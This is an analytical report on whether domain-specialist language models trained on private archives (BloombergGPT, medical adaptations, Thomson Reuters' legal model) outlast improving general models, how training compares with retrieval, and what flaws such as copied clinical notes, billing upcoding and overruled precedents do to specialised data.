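Thomson took about two years to build, and general models improved a great deal in that time. One objection to building a specialist model is that general models will keep improving after it is finished, and a better one will overtake it before it has paid for itself.

If a larger general model overtakes a data holder's model, the holder may be able to recover by training a newer open model on the same data. It would be more serious if the data helped each new generation of models less than the last, because the data would then lose its value for training.

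### BloombergGPT and GPT-4

Bloomberg's financial model is the classic example of a specialist model that general models overtook. Wu, İrsoy and colleagues (2023) published *BloombergGPT* in the same month that OpenAI released GPT-4. They trained a model with 50 billion parameters from scratch on 569 billion tokens, about half of them financial, and argued that earlier specialist models had shown that general models could not replace specialist ones.

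By that summer, Li, Chan and colleagues had run OpenAI's models on the same kinds of public financial tests for *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023). They took the scores for BloombergGPT and three earlier general models from published results. The table's last row shows the percentage of correct answers, and the other rows show F1 scores, which penalise both missed and wrong answers.

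| Task | Best of three earlier general models | BloombergGPT | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of financial news | 50 | 51 | 79 | 86 |
| Sentiment towards a particular subject | 53.1 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 88.1 |
| Classifying headlines | 79.4 | 82.2 | 74.8 | 86.0 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 61.0 | 60.8 | 51.5 | 56.7 |
| Questions about financial reports | 36.3 | 43.4 | 59.9 | 76.5 |

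BloombergGPT beat the earlier general models, including one with three and a half times as many parameters, on four of the five tasks, so the financial text evidently helped. But GPT-4 then beat BloombergGPT on four of the five. Its largest leads were in classifying the sentiment of financial news and in answering questions about reports, which takes several steps of arithmetic. BloombergGPT stayed ahead only in finding names, where GPT-NeoX, a general model with 20 billion parameters, did just as well as BloombergGPT.

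Small models trained for a single task held up better. A version of BERT trained to classify headlines scored 95.4, nine points above GPT-4. At finding names, a simple statistical method scored 82.7 after training on similar agreements, but only 17.2 after training on general text. For these tasks, a few labelled examples that closely matched the task helped more than hundreds of billions of tokens about finance. But GPT-4 beat the best specialised system by 15 points at answering questions about reports.

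GPT-4 differed from BloombergGPT in size, computing power, post-training and data, and it may have been trained on some of the public test questions, so the comparison can't show why it won. Li and colleagues did not have Bloomberg's internal tests, which Wu and colleagues considered closest to BloombergGPT's intended use. GPT-4's win is also weak evidence about private data, since Bloomberg's own writing made up only 0.7% of BloombergGPT's training corpus.

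### The bitter lesson

People who expect general models to win often appeal to Sutton's (2019) conclusion in *The Bitter Lesson*, drawn from 70 years of AI research, that general methods which take advantage of growing computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. In chess, and in Go 20 years later, programs based on massive search defeated programs that tried to capture how people understand the game. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.

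Sutton describes a recurring pattern in which researchers build their knowledge into a system, which helps at first and satisfies them, but progress then levels off. The breakthrough comes from an opposing approach that uses much more computation for search or learning. The lesson is bitter because researchers have spent years on the losing approach.

Sutton's argument is against writing human knowledge into programs by hand, and it does not cover which data to train on. He credits learning from huge training sets for much of the progress in speech recognition. Training a model on 200 billion tokens of legal text applies a general method to particular data, so his argument does not apply to it. It applies better to a system that reasons through a legal problem by following steps that lawyers have programmed.

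Sutton also assumes that computation will keep getting cheaper and makes no claim about what happens when data run short. The Chinchilla formula implies that extra computing power can make up for missing data only up to a point. Sutton's point that time spent on one approach is lost to the other does apply to data holders, though. A company that spends two years on its own model could have spent that time building products on general models.

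### Medical models against their own base models

The fairest way to measure the effect of specialised training is to compare a specialised model with the model it started from. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison for seven medical language models on exam-style questions. With three worked examples in the prompt, the medical models won 12.1% of the comparisons, tied 49.8% and lost 38.2%.

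*The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2025), an extended version, covers ten models and adds questions about real clinical notes. Developers made these models, which have 7 to 70 billion parameters, by training versions of Llama or Mistral further on medical text. Jeong and colleagues resampled the test questions 10,000 times and counted a win or a loss only when the difference was statistically significant.

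| Questions | Method | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | No examples | 9.0% | 56.2% | 34.8% |
| Medical knowledge | Three examples | 12.4% | 49.4% | 38.2% |
| Medical knowledge | Fine-tuned on the task | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |
| Clinical notes | No examples | 28.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| Clinical notes | Three examples | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |
| Clinical notes | Fine-tuned on the task | 6.7% | 90.7% | 2.7% |

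The medical models' worst result, losing 56.7% of comparisons on clinical notes, comes from a narrow set of tests. Datasets with longer notes were excluded because they left no room for three examples. That left three datasets, or 30 comparisons across the ten models, of which the medical models won eight, tied five and lost 17. Two of the datasets involve working out what an abbreviation in a note stands for, the third involves judging whether a statement follows from a note, and none requires a diagnosis.

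Some of the losses also came from models not giving one of the permitted answers. When Jeong and colleagues restricted the models to those options, the share of losses in that row fell to 43.3% and the share of wins rose to 33.3%. BioMedGPT-LM-7B, for example, had often refused to answer or produced irrelevant text. Further training had probably damaged some models' ability to follow instructions, which is a different problem from failing to learn medicine.

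Fine-tuning lets both models in a pair learn the task and the expected answer format. After fine-tuning, the medical models never lost on medical knowledge, but their gain was only 1.6 percentage points on average. On clinical notes, nearly every comparison was a tie. A hospital with labelled examples of a task would therefore have gained little by starting from one of these medical models.

#### Why the prompts matter

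Developers often compare their medical model with a rival built on a different base model, so theirs may win only because its base was better. Comparing models built on the same base removes that problem, but the choice of prompt can still distort the result.

Language models are sensitive to prompt details as small as the punctuation after the word "Question", and the best format for one model is rarely the best for another. Jeong and colleagues therefore tried up to 110 combinations of format and examples for each model on a separate set of questions, and kept the best. They left the format unchanged for medical models that came with a recommended one, which may have given the base models a slight advantage.

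Tuning the prompt for only one of the models being compared can reverse the outcome. When each model had its own tuned prompt with three examples, Clinical-Camel-70B won none of its comparisons with its base model on medical knowledge and lost 36.4%. When both models used the prompt chosen for Clinical-Camel, it won 54.5% and lost none. Across all the medical models, the win rate on medical knowledge without examples rose from 9.0% to 74.2% when Jeong and colleagues tuned prompts only for the medical models and ignored whether differences could be due to chance. None of the original publications on these models tested for statistical significance, so many of the gains they reported may be illusory.

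#### What these models had already read

The developers adapted nearly all of these models on public text, mainly articles from PubMed, a database of medical research. Common pretraining datasets often include the same articles, so the base models had probably already been trained on much of this text. The experiment is therefore good evidence that more training on familiar public text adds little, but much weaker evidence about training on a hospital's private notes, which differ from journal articles in vocabulary, grammar and layout.

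Better base models may also gain less from fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, three of the four models built on Llama 2 won 75% of their comparisons on medical knowledge, while the two built on the newer Llama 3 won 50% and 25%. However, these percentages come from at most four comparisons per model, and the developers used different training data.

### When larger models gain more

In *The interplay between domain specialization and model size*, Malaquias Junior, Pires and colleagues (2025) found that specialisation mattered more as models grew. They had expected it to matter less, since a large model has room for both general and specialised knowledge.

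The researchers started from Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters and a collection of 58 billion tokens of Portuguese web pages. They used classifiers to select 8.4 billion tokens each of legal, medical and accounting text. At each size, they trained one model on each of these sets and one on the whole collection, all for the same number of tokens, so the specialised models went through their text seven times and the general ones went through theirs once. They then measured each model's perplexity on the letter of the correct answer in Brazilian professional exams from 2023 and 2024.

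The specialised models had lower perplexity than general models of the same size in every case. In law, the general model with 1.5 billion parameters needed 1.6 times as much training to reach its best result as the specialised model needed to match it. At 14 billion parameters, the general model needed 4.3 times as much. The gap in perplexity also widened with size in medicine and accounting, but not in law.

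The rise in the ratio from 1.6 to 4.3 does not necessarily mean that larger models learned more from the legal text. The smallest legal model performed best after 33.6 billion tokens, or four passes through the data, and the largest after 12.6 billion, or one and a half passes. A larger model may learn more from each pass, but it may also start to overfit sooner, as Chai and Xiong found with repeated web text. Either effect would raise the ratio. But the ratio understates how much training the general models would have needed to match the specialised ones, because even their best results were worse.

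Malaquias Junior and colleagues also checked whether their filters had simply picked better-written pages. If so, the specialised models should have done better on other subjects too. But the general models did better on Portuguese exams in other fields, so the content of the specialised text must account for at least part of the gain.

This is the best evidence that specialised data keep helping as models grow. But it covers only four model sizes, the largest of which is small by current standards. It also compares models of equal size, so it doesn't show whether a small specialist model would outperform a large general one.

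### German medicine and the next larger model

Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) at Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute, made that comparison in *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*. Strict data-protection rules often lead German hospitals to run models on their own machines, which favours small models. The researchers selected 7.3 million medical documents from a German web corpus, continued pretraining three models on them, and merged each result with the original model. The table shows average accuracy on four sets of medical questions in German.

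| Model | Before | After training and merging | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 49.7% | 56.5% | 6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.1% | 65.3% | 6.2 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 71.9% | 74.9% | 3.0 |

The adapted Qwen model closed about half of the gap to the unadapted 24-billion-parameter model. It scored close to the larger model in anatomy (65.2% against 66.7%) but far below it on medical licensing exam questions (54.2% against 68.8%). Choosing a better base model also mattered more than adaptation. Qwen2.5-7B without any medical training outscored the adapted Mistral-7B, which is about the same size.

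The benefit of adaptation shrank much less in the largest model than the gains in points suggest. That model gained the fewest points, which seems to support the objection, but it also had the fewest errors left to correct. Adaptation removed about 11% of its errors, compared with 13% of Mistral-7B's and 15% of Qwen's. The adapted 24-billion-parameter model had the highest score, so a hospital with the hardware to run it would have no reason to choose between size and specialisation.

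*When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues, 2026), a second paper by the same group, appeared in November. The group tested eight Qwen models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, at 18 checkpoints each as they trained on the German medical text. At each checkpoint, the researchers measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions and had GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, judge which of two written answers to a medical request was better.

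Larger adapted models came closer to the next size up. After adaptation, Qwen2.5-7B's preference score against the general 14-billion-parameter model rose from 0.26 to 0.46, where 0.5 means equally good. The 3-billion-parameter version's score against the 7-billion-parameter model rose only from 0.07 to 0.16. The newer Qwen3 models tended to gain less from adaptation than the Qwen2.5 models, and the largest, Qwen3-8B, had a slightly lower preference score after adaptation than before.

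#### Sounding like an expert

The adapted models look better on preference scores than on accuracy scores. The adapted Qwen2.5-7B nearly matched the 14-billion-parameter model in preference, but no adapted Qwen2.5 model got much above 93% of the next larger model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

Preference scores also levelled off sooner than accuracy, typically reaching 90% of their total gain after 1.7 billion tokens, compared with 3.5 billion for accuracy. Only six models had curves clear enough to compare on both measures, and preference levelled off first in five of them. The difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06).

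Separate ratings of the answers support the pattern. Helpfulness, clarity and engagement stopped improving early, whereas factuality kept rising until the end of training. Word choice, measured without an AI judge, also settled early, so the models had picked up the style of German doctors after about 1.9 billion tokens, while they were still learning the medicine.

Results were worse on 180 health conversations scored against criteria written by physicians. Only two of the eight models finished above their starting points, and they were also the two with the clearest gains in accuracy. This is not a clinical test, because an AI model did the scoring and most of the conversations were machine translations, but it is a reason not to judge a specialist model by which answer reads better. The group's April paper had reported that adaptation made Qwen2.5-7B win about 3.5 times as often against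 the 24-billion-parameter model, and that figure also came from an AI judge.

### Broader data for larger models

A developer can also specialise by discarding text that looks irrelevant. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a study from Apple, tested how strict this filtering should be. The researchers ranked web documents by their similarity to questions from ten standard benchmarks, then trained models on the top 3%, 10% or 30% of the text, or on all of it.

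The best share to keep grew with the computing budget. It was about 3% for a run of 10²⁰ operations and about 30% for one of 10²³. The researchers fitted this rule:

F = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25

The best percentage of text to keep, F, grows by a factor of about 1.8 with each tenfold increase in C, the number of operations in the training run. A small model can learn only a limited amount and does best with the most relevant documents, while a large model learns what it can from those and also benefits from the variety in the rest.

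If the rule held at larger scales, the best share would reach 100% at about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly a tenth of the computing used for Grok 4. The largest general models would then need no filtering for relevance. However, the researchers trained no models near that scale, and they note that another formula might fit better as the share approaches 100%. They also found that the best share rises much more slowly when a model of fixed size trains for longer, which is how developers often train models.

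The result is a reason not to train a large model on legal text alone, but it doesn't make legal text useless, because the best documents are still in the larger selection. Targeted selection kept helping from 10¹⁹ to 10²² operations. Keeping the most relevant 10% of the text matched existing filtering methods with 1.8 to 2.8 times less computing. The benefit was generally larger for tests of knowledge. Compared with no filtering, targeted selection needed 10.4 times less computing for easy science questions but only 1.8 times less for a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. That is encouraging for fields such as law and medicine, where knowing particular facts matters a lot.

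### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how much similar text the base models had already been trained on. Jeong and colleagues tested models adapted mostly on English medical articles, which were probably already in general models' training data. Malaquias Junior and colleagues chose Portuguese because open training datasets contain little of it, and they expected specialisation to have a stronger effect there. DatologyAI's experiments with Japanese showed the same pattern. A general model has probably been trained on even less text resembling a bank's internal memos than text resembling Portuguese legal pages, but none of these experiments used such internal documents, so the size of the gain is a guess.

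The way developers train a model can also hide what it has learned. Jeong and colleagues tested the medical models as released, including some that had trouble giving a usable answer. Malaquias Junior and colleagues measured only the probability a model gave to the correct answer letter, so a model could score well even if it had become worse at following instructions. Doll and colleagues merged their models with the originals to restore that ability, as Thomson Reuters did with Thomson. Poor results from a model without such a repair do not prove that the data were useless.

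Larger models can make better use of specialised text even if a large general model still beats a small specialist, so the results on size conflict less than they appear to. The German experiments gave some evidence of both. This matters for data holders because they usually have to start from open models, which trail the best closed ones.

### How long does a lead last?

A saving in computing power gives a rough estimate of how long an advantage would last. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train leading models grows about fivefold a year. If better results came only from more computing power, general models would erase the 2.1-fold overall advantage of Apple's method over an existing filter in five or six months, and the 4.3-fold advantage in Portuguese law in about 11 months. At the slower rate of 2.5-fold growth a year, the advantages would last about 10 and 19 months.

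These are short periods for a company that takes two years to build a model. Thomson roughly matched the leading general models of mid-2026 in law, but by November a newer Gemini model was leading Harvey's legal benchmark. A data holder can renew its lead by training each new open model on the same archive, but only if the archive still improves that model. This should cost Thomson Reuters far less than its first attempt because it can reuse its earlier research.

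The estimate also assumes that general models can learn the same things from public text with enough computing power. That is plausible for the principles of law or medicine, but a general model cannot learn a fact recorded only in a private archive until its developer obtains the document or someone publishes the fact. A lead based on such facts could last for years. The advantages of 2.1 and 4.3 both come from public web text, so they do not indicate how large that lead would be.

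## Is it better to train on private data or to look it up?

With retrieval, a general model can use a private archive without being trained on it. If retrieval works as well as training, private data are still valuable, but they don't sustain scaling, because the model doesn't learn from them.

### How retrieval works

In a typical retrieval system, software cuts the documents into passages and converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. When a user asks a question, the software converts the question too and finds the passages with the closest embeddings. A second, slower model often reranks these passages, and the software then puts the best few into the prompt.

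Newer systems let the model decide what to search for. Chen and colleagues used one such system to test Thomson. In it, a planner splits a research question into three to five topics, and separate workers research each topic. The planner can start another round of research if something is missing, and a final step writes a report with citations.

Retrieval has practical advantages that training can't easily match. A new court ruling is available as soon as someone adds it to the database, rather than after the next training run. The answer can cite a document that the user can open and check. The software can also confirm that a user has permission to see a document before the model reads it, so a law firm can keep one client's files out of another client's answers. Deleting a document from the database keeps it out of later searches, but nobody can reliably delete a single document from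 a model's weights.

But searching a private archive is hard. *Generation-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that cutting documents into passages fragments the evidence, that a search may miss some of it, and that the passages it finds have to fit into limited space in the prompt. The documents Thomson Reuters works with often exceed 50,000 tokens, so an agent that opens too many runs out of room before it can write anything. A search can also turn up a ruling that a later court has overturned.

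Access to a good database does not guarantee good answers either. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024) tested legal research tools from the companies that own the main legal databases. LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research only 42%. Those tools used models from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to how accurate current tools are.

Training on private data may help with some parts of looking it up. A model that has learned a field's vocabulary and usual arguments is more likely to pick out the relevant passage, and may search for an exception that the question doesn't mention. It may also need to read less for each answer, as in Harvey's experiment with an invented law firm, and so save time and money.

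### Thomson with and without Westlaw

Thomson Reuters has published three tests relevant to this choice. *Thomson Reuters Built Its Own AI Model* (Hron and Schwarz, 2026) describes the first, which used 53 legal research questions written by the company's experts. The company's model, Thomson, searched Westlaw and Practical Law, the company's collection of legal guidance, while leading general models searched the open web. Thomson scored 0.83 on factuality, compared with 0.65 and 0.68 for two general models. Kardos-Nyheim reports that all three scored nearly the same on completeness.

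A correct claim with a poor citation counts against the model on factuality. Kardos-Nyheim treats the result as evidence that a company can build this kind of reliability into the model itself. But Thomson differed from its rivals in both its training and its sources, and the test cannot separate their effects.

In the second test, the company gave four models the same search access to its content. Hron told LawNext that their overall scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.91, and that Thomson scored 0.89. Chen and colleagues later published scores from what appears to be the same test for more models, including Qwen3.5-397B, the open model that Thomson is based on.

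| Model, with the same legal content | Factuality | Completeness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Thomson | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.81 |

Qwen, which was not trained on the archive, scored higher on factuality than Thomson. Training on the archive therefore cannot explain Thomson's lead in the first test, which must have come from Westlaw or from differences between Qwen and the rival models.

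Training did improve completeness. This may mean that Thomson became better at identifying what to look for, although its training also used similar expert-written checklists. The benefit was larger for the small version of Thomson, whose completeness rose from 0.71 to 0.81. The small version scored 0.85 overall, close to the large Qwen model's 0.87, with less than a tenth of the parameters. For a company that runs millions of searches, the saving from using a smaller model may be a better reason to train than any gain in quality.

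In the third test, 35 attorney-editors wrote 3,035 tasks like those they would give a language model at work, about two-thirds of them legal. They compared pairs of answers without knowing which system produced each. Thomson could search legal databases and Reuters news, while its rivals, two Claude models and three GPT models, could search the web. On legal tasks, the editors preferred Thomson 54% to 64% of the time and the rival 26% to 33%, depending on the rival. The results were closer on general tasks, where Thomson won 43% and lost 40% against GPT-5.6 Terra.

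The editors judged general models that searched only the web to be about as sound on the law as Thomson's specially trained model with Westlaw. On a scale of 100, Thomson's average for legal soundness ranged from 1.2 points below its rival's to 2.4 above. It led by 5 to 10 points on completeness and 6 to 9 on usefulness. This is almost the reverse of the first test, where the models were level on completeness but far apart on factuality, so a data holder should be careful about basing a sales pitch on either result.

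Chen and colleagues also compared the full system with a version of Thomson that used the same trained model but could search only Reuters news. On legal tasks, the editors preferred the full system 57% of the time and the news-only version 24%, a margin about as wide as Thomson's lead over its rivals. If Thomson had learned enough from the archive to answer from memory, removing the legal databases should have hurt its results much less. On general tasks, the news-only version did slightly better, winning 39% to 32%.

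The study's editors probably work for Thomson Reuters and may prefer answers in the company's style, and a link to Westlaw could have revealed which system wrote an answer. The study also did not include Qwen with the same databases, a comparison that would have shown how much the editors valued the training.

### A programming system that models had not seen

Retrieval did much worse at C3 AI, a company that sells AI software to businesses. Its products describe data using the proprietary Type System, which does not appear in public training data. Lorica reports company figures showing that retrieval alone passed 11% of C3 AI's internal coding tests. Leading models with agents and tools passed about 60%, but took roughly two minutes per response. C3 AI trains its own model, Narwhal, for this work and has repeated the process with five generations of open models.

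Lorica concludes that the information was available but the models had not learned how the system worked. This is plausible, because writing code in an unfamiliar system takes practice as well as documentation. But the rise from 11% to 60% came without any training on C3 AI's data, so much of the original failure was due to crude retrieval. The strongest argument for training in this case is the two-minute wait. The figures come from a vendor that wrote the tests and sells the resulting products, and they do not show how far training can reduce the remaining 40% failure rate.

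### Teaching a model new facts

Controlled experiments can separate the two uses of data better than company tests can. For *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) wrote more than 10,000 multiple-choice questions about events in 2024, which was after their models' training data ended. Each question required combining several facts. The articles behind the questions were public, but as new to the models as a private archive would be. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, where guessing would give 25%.

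| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 27.6 | 27.8 |
| Continued pretraining on the articles | 32.0 | 32.9 |
| Retrieval from the articles | 65.4 | 67.2 |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 81.3 | 83.2 |

Continued pretraining barely helped, although the researchers used low-rank adaptation, which may have limited the gain. Fine-tuning scored highly, but the training and test questions came from the same short passages, so training may have revealed many of the test answers.

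Models seem to need to see a fact stated in many different ways before they can use it, and a small archive may state each fact only once. One remedy is to have a model write a large amount of new text about the same documents. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes one such method, EntiGraph, which picks out the people and things in a document and writes about how they are related. Training on this text gave over 80% of the improvement that retrieval gave, and combining the two did better than retrieval alone.

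In *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026), Han, Kim and colleagues made training more accurate than retrieval. They started with 265 stories, about 1.6 million tokens, and generated up to 700 million tokens from them. Four existing methods, including EntiGraph, levelled off at least 4.6% below retrieval. Mixing synthetic rewrites of the documents with synthetic questions and explained answers raised accuracy to 67.0%, which was 2.6% better than retrieval in relative terms, or less than two percentage points. An improved version, tested with two models each on stories, medical documents and financial documents, beat retrieval in five of the six cases. Combining training with retrieval did 9.1% better than retrieval alone.

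This is the best evidence that training on a private archive can add something that looking it up does not. But according to the fitted curves, a model with 14 billion parameters needed 102 times as many synthetic tokens as there were in the original documents just to match retrieval, and one with 1.7 billion needed 813 times as many. At the lower ratio, an archive of 3 trillion tokens, such as Thomson Reuters', would need about 300 trillion synthetic tokens, as many as Epoch AI estimates there are in all usable public human text. Larger models would probably need fewer, but the method looks far better suited to a product manual or the files on one deal than to a whole legal database.

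Thomson's training mixture had only about one synthetic token for every token of company documents. If Han and colleagues' results apply to Thomson, it probably learned few of the archive's rarer facts, which would explain why it did so much worse without its databases.

### Exams and familiar text

Retrieval helps less when a question mainly requires reasoning. In *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, Buskila (2026) tested the 4-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 3 and its medical counterpart, MedGemma, on 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam.

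| Model | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 46.4% | 47.3% |
| MedGemma | 53.3% | 51.4% |

Medical training added 6.8 points, while retrieval made no statistically significant difference to either model. Retrieval corrected 156 of Gemma's wrong answers but made 145 of its right answers wrong. A small model may have trouble telling useful passages from distracting ones.

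The retrieval system was also weak, because it supplied three passages per question, taken from explanations written for a different exam. In *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025) got much better results by searching about 1.2 trillion tokens of web pages, papers and other public text. This raised a 6.4-billion-parameter model's scores by 16.6 points on college medicine questions and by 17.0 points on international law.

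Those gains came from the same datasets the models had been pretrained on. On a broad multiple-choice exam, adding retrieval helped as much, on average, as multiplying pretraining compute by 4.9. The figure fell to 2.9 for the largest model and could be even lower for leading models, which take hundreds of times as much compute to train.

Retrieval helped far more with obscure facts. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.5% of a set of short factual questions correctly from memory and 74.0% with retrieval. Many of the answers are in Wikipedia, which developers routinely include in training data. Training on a document therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can recall the document's contents, and a company that trains a model on its archive will still need to search the archive.

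Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, measured how much of retrieval's benefit depends on new information. They trained models with up to 3 billion parameters on web text and let them search either their own training data or unseen text. For the larger models, searching the training data gave 72% to 92% of the benefit of searching unseen text. The unseen text probably contained few new facts, though, because it came from the same web corpus as the training data. A bank's loan files would be very different, and Yang and colleagues' questions about 2024 are a better guide to that case.

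Singh and colleagues also compared adding a token to the pretraining data with adding one to a collection the model can search. Once a model had trained on more than about five tokens per parameter, which current models far exceed, an extra searchable token improved its predictions of correct answers more than an extra pretraining token did. But a collection with one token per parameter typically gave 91% of the largest gain they measured, and making it up to 20 times larger added little. These were general questions that many documents could help answer, whereas a legal question that depends on one local rule requires a document containing that rule.

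### Selling access

A publisher that sells access to its archive can charge for each search and withdraw access if the terms no longer suit it, and the archive becomes more useful as the models that search it improve. LawNext notes that new software connectors make it easier to link general models to legal databases. Selling access this way adds nothing to the pool of training data. It also weakens the holder claim, because the holder's advantage then comes from controlling the database, and it doesn't need its own model.

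Thomson Reuters still uses outside models for most of this work. Lorica reports that its own model, Thomson, handles 5% to 10% of the model use in CoCounsel, which also runs on Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's models. The company uses Thomson mainly to review large batches of contracts. The customer supplies the text for these reviews, and the cost per page matters more than what the model learned from Westlaw.

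## What is wrong with specialised data, and how far can it be repaired?

A model takes on an archive's defects whether it trains on the archive or searches it. Hospitals, courts and publishers wrote their documents to treat patients, get paid, settle disputes or sell subscriptions, and each purpose leaves its own errors and gaps. Developers can repair some of these before training, but others are hard even to detect because they concern things nobody wrote down.

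### Copied notes

Doctors often begin a new note by copying an old one. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) measured duplication in all 104 million notes that staff at Penn Medicine, a hospital group in Philadelphia, wrote about almost 2 million adult patients from 2015 to 2020. The study counted a word as duplicated if it belonged to a run of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's record. By that test, 50.1% of the 33 billion words were duplicated. The share rose from 33% in 2015 to 54% in 2020, and nearly half of the duplicated text came from another author's note.

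At 0.8 words per token, the notes contain about 41 billion tokens, of which about 21 billion are new. A hospital that quoted the raw figure would overstate its new text by a factor of about two, and probably more, because the test misses paraphrases. In a single pass over the raw notes, a model also trains several times on the passages that doctors copied most, which increases the risk of memorisation.

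Estimates of copying in clinical notes depend heavily on the method. *Detecting clinically relevant new information in clinical notes across specialties and settings* lists earlier results ranging from 9% to 78%. The 9% is the share of progress notes with a copied run of at least 40 words, while the 78% is the average share of redundant text in the notes doctors write when handing patients over to a colleague. One of the earlier studies found that redundancy made automatic analysis of the notes less reliable.

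Copying also spreads mistakes. If one note lists an allergy the patient doesn't have, for example, later authors can copy the error until there are too many copies to correct.

Software can delete the repeated passages and keep the first, but a copied sentence is ambiguous. It may mean that the patient still has the condition, or that nobody checked. Steinkamp and colleagues argue against simply banning copying, because doctors do it to keep important facts visible in records that few people have time to read. They would replace separate notes with shared documents that staff edit and that keep a history of earlier versions. These documents would make much better training data, but the change would only improve future notes.

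### Diagnoses and billing

Hospitals record diagnosis codes partly to get paid. Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, pays private insurers more for patients with more serious diagnoses, but in traditional Medicare, diagnoses do not affect most payments to doctors. *Upcoding* (Geruso and Layton, 2020) estimated that patients in the private plans have risk scores 6% to 16% higher than they would have in traditional Medicare.

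A model trained on both groups could learn to overestimate how sick privately insured patients are. Its loss would fall as it got better at predicting how each hospital bills, so developers could not detect the problem from the loss. They can check the codes against other evidence, for example by counting patients as diabetic only if their blood tests or prescriptions agree. This works poorly for conditions such as back pain, which no routine test can confirm.

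### Who gets care

A person who never sees a doctor looks healthy in a hospital's records. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined software that chose patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the software underestimated how ill Black patients were. Removing the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those chosen from 17.7% to 46.5%. In this case, the software could be repaired by predicting illness instead of cost, because the records contained direct measures of health.

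The timing of care carries information too. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data due to processes within the healthcare system*, studied laboratory tests at two Boston hospitals. For 118 of 174 tests, the time and frequency of the orders predicted three-year survival better than the results did. Doctors order a test in the middle of the night because they are worried. A model can use this, but its predictions may fail when a hospital changes its rules for ordering tests.

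Gao and colleagues tested how far RAVEN, their model of patient records, depended on such patterns. They trained simple models on little more than age, sex, race and the number of visits and codes. Among people aged 45 and over, the best of these predicted heart failure within two years with an AUROC of 0.739, against 0.810 for RAVEN. Since guessing scores 0.5, the simple model had about three-quarters of RAVEN's lead over chance, though age probably accounts for much of that. When they compared patients of similar age and the same sex, RAVEN was ahead in 73 of 88 comparisons. A check like this can show that a model has learned more than who attends, but describing the people who never attended requires outside data, such as surveys.

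### Past treatment as a guide

Models trained on patient records learn what doctors did, including their mistakes. *Prevalence of Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescriptions Among US Ambulatory Care Visits* (Fleming-Dutra, Hersh and colleagues, 2016) estimated that about 30% of antibiotic prescriptions to American outpatients were inappropriate, and a model that predicted prescriptions perfectly would repeat the inappropriate ones too.

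Data can also mislead a model when good treatment hides a patient's risk. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a model that learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often in the data, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, where many recovered. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have put those patients in danger.

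Caruana and colleagues used a type of model that let doctors see the asthma rule and remove it, but a model with a billion parameters has no such rule to delete. Developers can instead train on outcomes as well as decisions, and compare similar patients who received different treatments, but the records often omit why doctors chose each treatment. A larger archive can't replace a randomised trial, which is the surest way to learn which treatment works.

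### Old law, local law and missing cases

Legal archives preserve rules that courts have since abandoned. In 2024 the US Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, a 1984 decision that had told judges to defer to government agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws. Lower courts had relied on it in about 17,000 decisions. A publisher can't delete these decisions, because the Supreme Court said their specific results still stand even though it rejected the method behind them. Chen and colleagues note that some very old precedents remain binding, so a publisher can't filter by age either.

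Legal publishers already employ editors to track how later courts treated each ruling. A developer can label every document with its current legal status and a date before training. The labels go out of date as soon as a court overrules another ruling, so a trained model still has to look up the current status.

Law also varies from place to place. *LEXam* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions from 340 law exams at the University of Zurich. The models did better on international law and general legal principles than on Swiss law. Language may explain part of this. With 32 options per question, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 49.6% of the English questions correctly and 27.6% of the German ones. But its scores on the English and interdisciplinary questions were identical, both here and on the four-option version, so these were probably the same questions, and the test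 can't separate the effect of language from that of subject.

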